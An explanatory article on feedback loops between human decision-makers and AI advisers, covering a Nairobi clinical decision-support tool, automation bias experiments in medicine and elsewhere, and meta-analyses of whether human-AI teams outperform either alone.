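# Feedback loops between human decision-makers and AI advisers

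## What is a human-AI decision loop?

A human-AI decision loop is a cycle in which advice from an AI system affects a person's decision and the decision affects later advice. The system is an adviser because it recommends a judgement or an action, while a person makes the final decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) notes that such predictions increasingly inform the decisions of people such as bank clerks, hiring managers and case workers. Testing a system on a fixed set of cases measures how good individual pieces of advice are, but not how the person's response then changes the case, the person, or the records developers use to build the next version of the system.

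### An adviser in a Nairobi clinic

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses an adviser called AI Consult, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). When a clinician finishes an important field of the medical record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In every case the clinician decides what to do.

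In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, who sees patients on her own at one of the clinics, described a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but the AI tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started him on medication.

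The advice changed what Njeri did, which in turn affected the information that later advice would be based on. Once a clinician types such a finding into the notes, the next check uses a fuller record. The boy will come to his next visit with a diagnosis and a prescription. Njeri may also start listening to more infants' hearts without a prompt, or she may come to rely on the yellow box for one.

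Korom and colleagues, most of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In a later randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patient encounters, WEMU reports, physicians again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool, but the trial found no evidence of better patient outcomes. There were 23% fewer treatment failures with the tool, but the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

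### Four loops at four speeds

The Nairobi case contains several cycles that run at very different speeds.

| Loop | Time for one pass | What the decision changes | At Penda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Seconds to minutes | The draft that the AI checks next | The clinician edits the notes and AI Consult checks them again |
| Return | Hours to months | The situation that the person brings back | A treated patient comes back with new symptoms |
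| Adaptation | Weeks to years | The person's trust, habits and skill | Clinicians trigger fewer red alerts over time |
| Retraining | Months to years | The data behind the next model | Absent: Penda prompts a general model and does not train it on its own cases |

The revision loop can go wrong within a single visit. During Penda's testing, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of the section the clinician was still writing. The unfinished notes could trigger another red alert, and acknowledging that one triggered another check. Engineers ended the cycle by changing the system so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

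In the return loop, the person acts and then brings the consequences back to the adviser. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), a paper on decision-making in companies, describes a sequence of trigger, decision and execution, in which something observed during execution can trigger another decision. For instance, a manager who cuts a price on an AI's advice returns to it a month later with different sales figures and perhaps news of a competitor's response.

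Adaptation is harder to see because the software stays the same. At Penda, among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits whose first output was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians improving their practice. Part of the fall could reflect more complete paperwork, since missing vital signs alone could trigger a red alert. Under either explanation, clinicians changed what they did in response to the adviser.

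Retraining means fitting a new version of a model to data collected while an earlier version was in use. Penda has no retraining loop, although its staff did something similar by hand. In early tests, red alerts for missing details of medical history came up too often, so the staff loosened the threshold.

The fast loops run inside the slow ones. A clinician may go through the revision loop thousands of times in a year, and the trust she builds along the way affects how closely she reads the next alert. A one-week study can measure the revisions well but miss the change in trust.

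Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops in a different way, by the part of a machine-learning system that the decision affects. They start from an open-loop system, in which data goes in, a decision comes out and nothing returns. The loop closes when the decision alters one of the earlier parts, and they distinguish five ways for this to happen. Lending supplies an example of each:

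- In a sampling loop, refusals discourage some groups from applying, which changes who turns up next.
- In an individual loop, the loan changes the borrower's real ability to repay.
- In a feature loop, the loan changes the borrower's credit score, which is only a measure of that ability.
- In an outcome loop, the bank charges a high interest rate because the model predicts default, and the high rate makes default more likely. The loop closes once the bank uses that default as data.
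- In a model loop, the bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, and it trains the next model on them.

Several of these can run at once in the same bank. The scheme covers the return and retraining loops well, but none of the five describes a change in the loan officer, because the "individual" is always the person the decision is about. The adaptation loop must therefore be explained separately, and most of the evidence for it comes from psychology and the study of automation.

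### Gain

A loop's gain is the factor by which an error grows or shrinks in one pass. Feedback that enlarges an error is reinforcing, and feedback that shrinks it is correcting. With a gain of g, an error is gⁿ times its original size after n passes. After ten passes, it is about 6.2 times its original size at a gain of 1.2 and about 0.11 times at a gain of 0.8. Both gains change the error by 20% in the first pass, which might seem minor to someone who watched only that pass.

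Suppose a model overstates patients' risk of some disease by 10 percentage points. Doctors who partly rely on it record risks 8 points too high, and developers fit the next version to those records. The overstatement drops to 8 points, then to 6.4, and after ten new versions to about 1. If the doctors instead add a margin for safety and record risks 12 points too high, the overstatement grows to about 62 points after ten new versions.

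Real loops also add new error on each pass. If each pass adds an amount b, the error in a loop with a gain of 0.8 settles at b/(1 − 0.8), or 5b, instead of shrinking to zero. At that size, the fifth of the error that the loop removes on each pass equals the amount added. This is a stable point, a state the loop stays in once it gets there, but not necessarily a good one.

Corrections can also overshoot. If a user responds to an overestimate of 10 with an underestimate of 8, the gain is −0.8, and the error alternates between overestimates and underestimates as it shrinks. At a gain of −1.2, the error alternates but grows. Pagan and colleagues therefore warn that correcting feedback does not guarantee stability. They add that reinforcing feedback is certain to make errors grow without limit only in linear systems, where, roughly, the gain stays the same however large the error becomes. The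 overstated risk in the example cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually stop growing. Most human-AI loops have limits of this kind, so a single gain value describes them only over a certain range.

### Origins in the control room and the cockpit

The study of these problems began with factories and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a designer who tries to remove the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator every task the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard ones, such as taking over when something has gone wrong. Meanwhile, the operator's skills decay from lack of practice. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. After years of only watching a machine, a skilled operator may control it like an inexperienced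 one.

After about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge also asked on what basis a human should judge a computer's decisions if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Her brief remarks on computer advice fit today's advisers closely. A person who follows advice, she wrote, reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions unaided, and gets no practice in thinking the problem through.

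In the 1990s Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, coined the term automation bias for the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, separates two kinds of error that result. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a clinician drops a drug the patient needs because a red alert wrongly advised against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a green tick leads a clinician to stop looking.

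Over-reliance means accepting advice that a person should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that they should have accepted. To count either one, a researcher needs the ground truth, which is the actual correct answer rather than what a person or model said it was. The ground truth is often unavailable in medicine, and the Penda studies used physicians' ratings of written notes instead.

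Skitka's report includes an experiment that measured omission errors. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some had an automated aid that announced the events, and the experimenters told them the aid could fail but the gauges were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Over all 100 events, though, students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68.

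Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The students barely achieved it. The aid was right on 88% of events, so a person who always followed it would have done about as well as the average student, who could also check the gauges. The Penda studies can't show whether clinicians using AI Consult achieved complementarity, because they compared clinicians with and without the tool but had no group in which the model decided alone.

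### Three senses of "unpredictable"

People call human-AI loops unpredictable for different reasons. Sometimes they mean that testing the human and the AI separately does not show how the two will behave together. In the NASA experiment, the aid alone failed to announce 6 events in 100, and students without an aid missed about 3% of those six. If students with the aid had watched their gauges just as closely, both would have missed about 0.18 events in 100. Instead, both missed 2.44, nearly 14 times as many, because the aid changed how the students watched. Separate tests would not have revealed this number, but a test of the two together did, so better testing can reduce this kind of unpredictability.

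Small differences at the start of a loop can also change where it ends. Pagan and colleagues simulated a system that recommends an item to users when it predicts their interest to be above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation raises the user's interest, and without recommendations it falls. Users who start a little above the middle therefore tend to drift towards the top, and users who start a little below it towards the bottom. Even someone who knows this simple rule in full cannot predict where a user near the middle will end up if they measure interest too coarsely to tell 0.49 from 0.51. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people in this way and does not test whether they do.

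Finally, an error rate that was correct when measured can be wrong a year later because people have adapted to the system. A forecast of Penda's red alerts based on the first weeks would have been about ten percentage points too high by the end of the study. The people affected by the decisions adapt too. Loan applicants who learn what a model rewards may open several credit lines to look like safer borrowers, with no change in their ability to repay, and the model's old accuracy figures then no longer apply to them. More testing before launch would not solve this, because these changes in behaviour only appear once the system has been in use for a while.

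### Is there a loop at all?

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must review or make a decision before it takes effect. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that most deployed systems described this way contain no loop. The phrase comes from the remote control of machines, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine, forming a loop. In a typical decision system, by contrast, information comes in from many sources, a previously trained model produces an output, a person looks at it and a decision goes out. Nobody routinely sends the outcome back to those sources.

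Wilson and colleagues accept one exception, interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback improves the model. But they say such systems are far from being used in decisions with serious consequences, and that their loops are meant for learning rather than oversight. They also think organisations have a motive for the loose language. On their reading of European data protection law, certain rights to access and explanation apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, so an organisation benefits from mentioning a human and leaving that person's role vague.

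This accurately describes the moment of decision in many systems, but AI Consult, which is already deployed, is an exception because the clinician's revised notes go back to the model within the same visit. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also treats human and machine as parts of one control loop in which they sense, decide and act on a shared task, and it rejects the picture of the human as a "static checkpoint". The paper proposes a way to study and design such systems, but it does not show that most of them work this way now.

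The slower loops can form even if nobody designed a return path. A bank that never reports outcomes to its loan officers still collects repayment data only from the people it lent to, and a reviewer who approves outputs all day still loses practice at judging cases unaided. Wilson and colleagues mostly set these loops aside because their subject is oversight. Their argument about oversight holds, because a loop can amplify an error as easily as correct it. Their objection applies fully to a reviewer who sees one output, signs it and never learns what happened next. That reviewer is one step in a sequence, and the organisation has to measure whether the step catches any errors.

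## How often do people follow wrong AI advice, and why?

Researchers test whether human reviewers catch errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. The results vary widely. In one experiment, army cadets switched from a right answer to an AI's wrong one in about 4% of trials. In another, inexperienced radiologists misjudged about 80% of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiments had different tasks and participants, and they also measured different outcomes.

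### What the experiments count

In a typical experiment, researchers choose cases with known correct answers and plant errors in some of the advice. Participants believe that an AI produced all of the advice.

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of wrong suggestions that match the participant's final answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists reading breast images, measures automation bias this way. But agreement can overstate the effect of the advice, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice on 100 cases, and a participant working alone would have made the same mistake on 30 of them. If 40 final answers match the AI's, agreement is 40%, but the advice added only about 10 errors.

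A switch from a right answer to a wrong one is stricter evidence that the advice caused the error, because the participant had already got the case right alone. To measure this, researchers have participants answer alone, see the advice and answer again, then count how many right first answers changed to the AI's wrong ones. Some participants would have changed their minds anyway, so an ideal experiment also has a group that answers twice without advice. Neither of the two studies below that count switches had such a group.

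Counting switches from right to wrong answers also misses the harm when someone goes from "I don't know" to a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect in its title even when the advice is wrong and participants earn more for accuracy.

The measured rate also depends on which decisions are counted. Suppose that in 20 of 100 decisions, the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. Only in those 20 can the person switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, so ten such switches are 10% of all decisions but 50% of the decisions where a switch was possible.

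For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance to it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 20, sees advice of 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice, 1 if they adopt it fully, and negative if they move away from it.

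None of these measures alone shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. A person who accepts everything from an AI that is right 95% of the time will score well without being able to tell the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for this ability. Out of 729 search results, they found 22 studies that measured it objectively, and 20 of those used novices as participants.

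### Wrong suggestions in medicine

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
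|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so the drop combines the loss of a helpful suggestion with the effect of a misleading one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was fictitious and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Sánchez accepts the study as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how often it misleads them in routine screening.

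In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, so their readings without AI serve as a baseline. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, one unusual reader could change the result, but the effect on the inexperienced readers was large.

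AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. Like Skitka's students, the readers were making omission errors.

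Qazi and colleagues used written cases instead of images in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Judges who did not know the group assignments gave this half an average score of 73.3% and the other half 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

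If all six cases count equally toward the score and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those three fell by about 28 points. As Sánchez points out, training did not prevent the harm. Because every participant had been trained, the trial could not test whether training reduced it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) counted how often pathology experts switched answers when given AI advice. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one form of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells.

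In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), the experts changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI prediction. In another 29, they changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct prediction. Harmful changes slightly outnumbered helpful ones, but the experts' estimates still got closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

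Both results can be true because only moves across the 25% line count as switches. If the true value is 20%, an expert who raises an estimate from 22% to 28% after seeing a prediction of 35% has switched from right to wrong by moving six points. Some of the 38 switches may also be ordinary variation between two readings weeks apart.

### Aircraft, emissions data and job applicants

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, counted how often people changed their answers within a single sitting. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their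 answer.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the public switched from a right answer to a wrong one after AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

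Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. Other causes are possible. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the analysis could not adjust for everything that distinguishes West Point cadets from the public.

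AI developers often have people check labels that an AI has suggested, and the checked labels feed directly into retraining. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of work. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten figures that supposedly came from an AI, and the researchers scored the answers on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

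People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so these results show how often people agreed with wrong suggestions, not how often the suggestions changed their answers.

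In hiring, there is often no single correct answer, so researchers compare people's choices with and without the AI. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites an experiment in which people selected candidates from different groups at equal rates on their own, but chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time when they used it. Because the rates were equal without the AI, the participants' existing preferences can't easily explain the shift.

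*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. Shaw and Nave treat AI as a third system, outside the brain, that can supplement or replace the other two. They ran three reasoning experiments with 1,372 people. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than when people worked unaided if the AI was right, and 15 points lower if it was wrong.

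The comparison with unaided reasoning shows that wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without it. It is harder to establish whether they surrendered in the full sense, because accuracy alone does not show how much they thought before agreeing. A person can examine a wrong argument carefully and still find it convincing.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | Why people accept wrong advice | What should affect how often they do |
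|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | Checking it takes work | The work involved in rejecting it, and the reward for being right |
| Anchoring | Seeing an answer pulls their own towards it | Whether they see an answer at all, even a worthless one |
| Perceived authority | They think a machine knows better | Whether the same advice carries an AI's name or a person's |
| Rational deference | The source is usually right | The source's track record and their own skill |

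Beck and colleagues directly tested whether people accept AI advice to save effort. Half of their participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. As the explanation predicts, this group rejected fewer figures than the others did. They accepted more wrong figures but also more correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. That difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

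Rewards had less effect. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top tenth, which made no meaningful difference, though the sum may have been too small. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, incentives improved performance, but a faulty AI still lowered accuracy. Lack of effort also does not easily explain why people missed so many errors about reporting rules, since someone who does not know a rule will not find the error by looking longer.

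Rosbach and colleagues report evidence of anchoring. In their statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the weight was 0.55 on the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's prediction. Under a ten-second time limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The limit did not make experts switch from a right estimate to a wrong one more often, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth than without the limit.

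The experts may have been rational to give the AI's predictions these weights, since splitting the difference is sensible when an adviser is independent and about as accurate as you are. Poor predictions also pulled their estimates, though by less, which is stronger evidence of anchoring. The clearest test of anchoring is to show people a number they know is irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman did this in 1974 and found that the number still biased people's judgements, but their experiment did not involve AI.

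Deferring to an AI can be a good policy and still lead to some errors. A radiologist in Dratsch's experiment who recognised the first ten suggestions as correct had good reason to trust the eleventh. If the radiologist started with no idea of the system's accuracy, a standard statistical rule would put the chance that the next suggestion was correct at 11/12, or about 92%. The radiologist would not know that the system was about to become much less reliable.

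*Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), a news report on Shaw and Nave's work, quotes them as writing that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational". Their figures support this. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, so if the AI is wrong in a share p of cases, the average change is 25 − 40p points. Their AI was wrong half the time, which gives an average gain of 5 points. If people respond to the AI in the same way at every error rate, the average change becomes negative only when the AI is wrong more than 62.5% of the time. However, people who kept the gains from right advice and ignored the wrong advice would have gained 12.5 points on average.

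Other results are mixed. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that a source had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still under way. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials with the well-tested sources and 4.6% with those still being tested, as rational deference predicts. The public switched at almost the same rate for both. In Beck's experiment, people treated the later figures the same way whether the first three were all right or all wrong. They may not have noticed the early errors, in which case they had no track record to learn from.

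In all three studies that compared medical readers by experience, the more experienced readers relied less on the AI. This fits both rational deference, because experts have more reason to trust themselves, and perceived authority, because novices may be more impressed by a machine.

Other evidence also supports the authority explanation. In Beck's experiment, participants with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong figures. In Shaw and Nave's, wrong answers reduced accuracy more among participants who trusted AI more. These are correlations, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why trainee radiologists changed their answers after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. About as often, the AI had drawn their attention to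 something they had overlooked, which is a good reason to change an answer. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

### Would the same error from a person do as much harm?

In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the trial measured the harm wrong information does regardless of its source. If they are right, a mistaken note from a senior colleague would have misled the physicians just as badly, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for the effect.

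The trial cannot answer this objection because both groups received advice from an AI. To settle it, researchers would need another group that received the same wrong advice attributed to a human expert. If the advice did more harm when attributed to the AI, that would show that the source matters. A group with no advice would also show how much of the 14-point difference came from wrong advice and how much from the loss of good advice.

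Qazi's trial has neither group, but two other experiments varied whether advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. In one, described by Sánchez, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. In Kahn's experiment, members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of trials with advice labelled as AI and 11.1% with advice labelled as a human analyst's. For cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These rates combine right and wrong advice, and participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so the rates are weaker evidence than Qazi's trial would provide with both groups added.

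The evidence so far favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. People seem to follow wrong advice mostly because it is advice, rather than because it comes from an AI. But both experiments changed only the label on the advice. A language model's fluent, confident explanations might still mislead people more than a colleague's brief note would, and Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. The objection also concerns the cause of the harm, not its size. Giving physicians wrong advice is a problem for a hospital whether or not a human's mistakes would have been equally persuasive.

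### Rejecting good advice

Rejecting correct AI advice can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In experiments on over-reliance, people also often reject correct advice. In Dratsch's study, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating to about 18% of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. In Beck's study, only 21% of participants accepted the AI's correct figure for one table from the company BlackBerry. Confirming that figure required knowledge of two different ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Participants rejected it because they lacked this knowledge, which also led people to accept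 wrong figures elsewhere.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement, despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans overall. People may therefore abandon a better algorithm after a single error that they would forgive in a colleague.

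People discount advice from other people too, so rejecting a machine's advice does not by itself show an aversion to machines. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of algorithmic advice in which they moved about 45%. These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that people sometimes give algorithmic advice more weight than human advice. In Kahn's experiment, people switched at similar rates after AI and human advice, which also counts against a general aversion to machines.

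Kahn and colleagues nevertheless report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials for the public and 44% for cadets, far above their rates of automation bias. The real rates are probably lower. The paper says these trials were ones in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but judging by the totals, they seem to include all the easier trials with AI advice. The public sample had 702 people with five easier rounds each, and about 45% of those rounds came with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 trials, close to the reported total of 1,592. If all those trials were included, the count of "rejected" correct advice includes people who were right from the start, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer.

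In Beck's experiment, people with less favourable attitudes to AI caught more wrong figures but also rejected more right ones. They were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which is unusually favourable to sceptics. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong advice and rejects 20% of right advice, while a more trusting person catches 50% and rejects 10%. If four in seven pieces of advice are wrong, the sceptic is right 74% of the time and the trusting person 67%. If only 5% of the advice is wrong, the sceptic is right 80% of the time and the trusting person 88%.

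## Does a person in the loop make the result better?

A person who checks an AI's advice can correct its errors, but can also overrule it when it is right. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two tests of whether such oversight works. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, which shows that the person has added something, and at least as well as the unaided person, which shows that the AI has done no harm. In published experiments, human-AI teams on average do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

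### An example with 100 cases

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, each with two possible answers, a person gets 80 right unaided. With an AI's advice on every case, the person accepts 95% of the right advice and rejects 30% of the wrong advice. If the AI is right on 90 cases, the person keeps 85.5 of those answers and corrects 3 of the 10 errors, for a total of 88.5. If the AI is right on only 60 cases and the person accepts and rejects advice at the same rates, the total is 69.

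| AI alone | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Together | Better partner alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 12 | 69 | 80 (person) |
| 80 | 76 | 6 | 82 | 80 (either) |
| 90 | 85.5 | 3 | 88.5 | 90 (AI) |
| 99 | 94.05 | 0.3 | 94.35 | 99 (AI) |

If the AI's accuracy is a, and the person accepts a share p of right advice and rejects a share q of wrong advice, then:

team accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × q

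For this person, the team does better than the person alone only if the AI is right more than about 77% of the time, and better than the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. The team can beat both (complementarity) only when the AI's accuracy is between those two figures, and it never beats the better of the two by more than 2 percentage points.

A person working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Someone who rejects 5% of the correct advice from a 90% accurate AI introduces 4.5 errors per 100 cases, so they must correct at least 45% of the AI's 10 errors to match its accuracy. With a 99% accurate AI, the same habit introduces almost 5 errors, and there is only one to correct. If the person's habits stay the same, their effect on the team's accuracy therefore gets worse as the AI improves.

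The potential gain is much larger than 2 points. If the person's errors were independent of those of the 90% accurate AI, both would be wrong on 2 cases in 100. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 98%.

### Averages across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To make different tasks comparable, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

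The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, teams did slightly better than the better partner (g = 0.19). That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who create something with an AI can leave the routine parts to it. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose between them.

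Which partner was better at the task mattered even more. Teams did better than either partner alone when the person was the better one (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying bird pictures, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

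If the person and the AI made unrelated errors, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird teams came close to that limit, but the review teams were less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

Most of those experiments predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of a person and an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments).

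Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether adding a person improved the result. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments also differed in other ways, and the authors treat the benefit of dividing the work as an idea to test. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

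Reviews limited to medicine reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently beat the model alone.

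### An AI that gradually fails

One of the main reasons for keeping a person involved is that the AI may stop working properly, and averages hide this. Schlicker and colleagues simulated such a failure with 48 participants. They call the participants physicians, but 18 (38%) were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

Each participant listened to 40 heart sound recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

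Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

In the first block, participants scored 81% and the AI scored 90%, so participants must have rejected at least 9% of its right answers. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided people. In the last block, all the advice was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 58% accuracy means that participants followed the advice 42% of the time.

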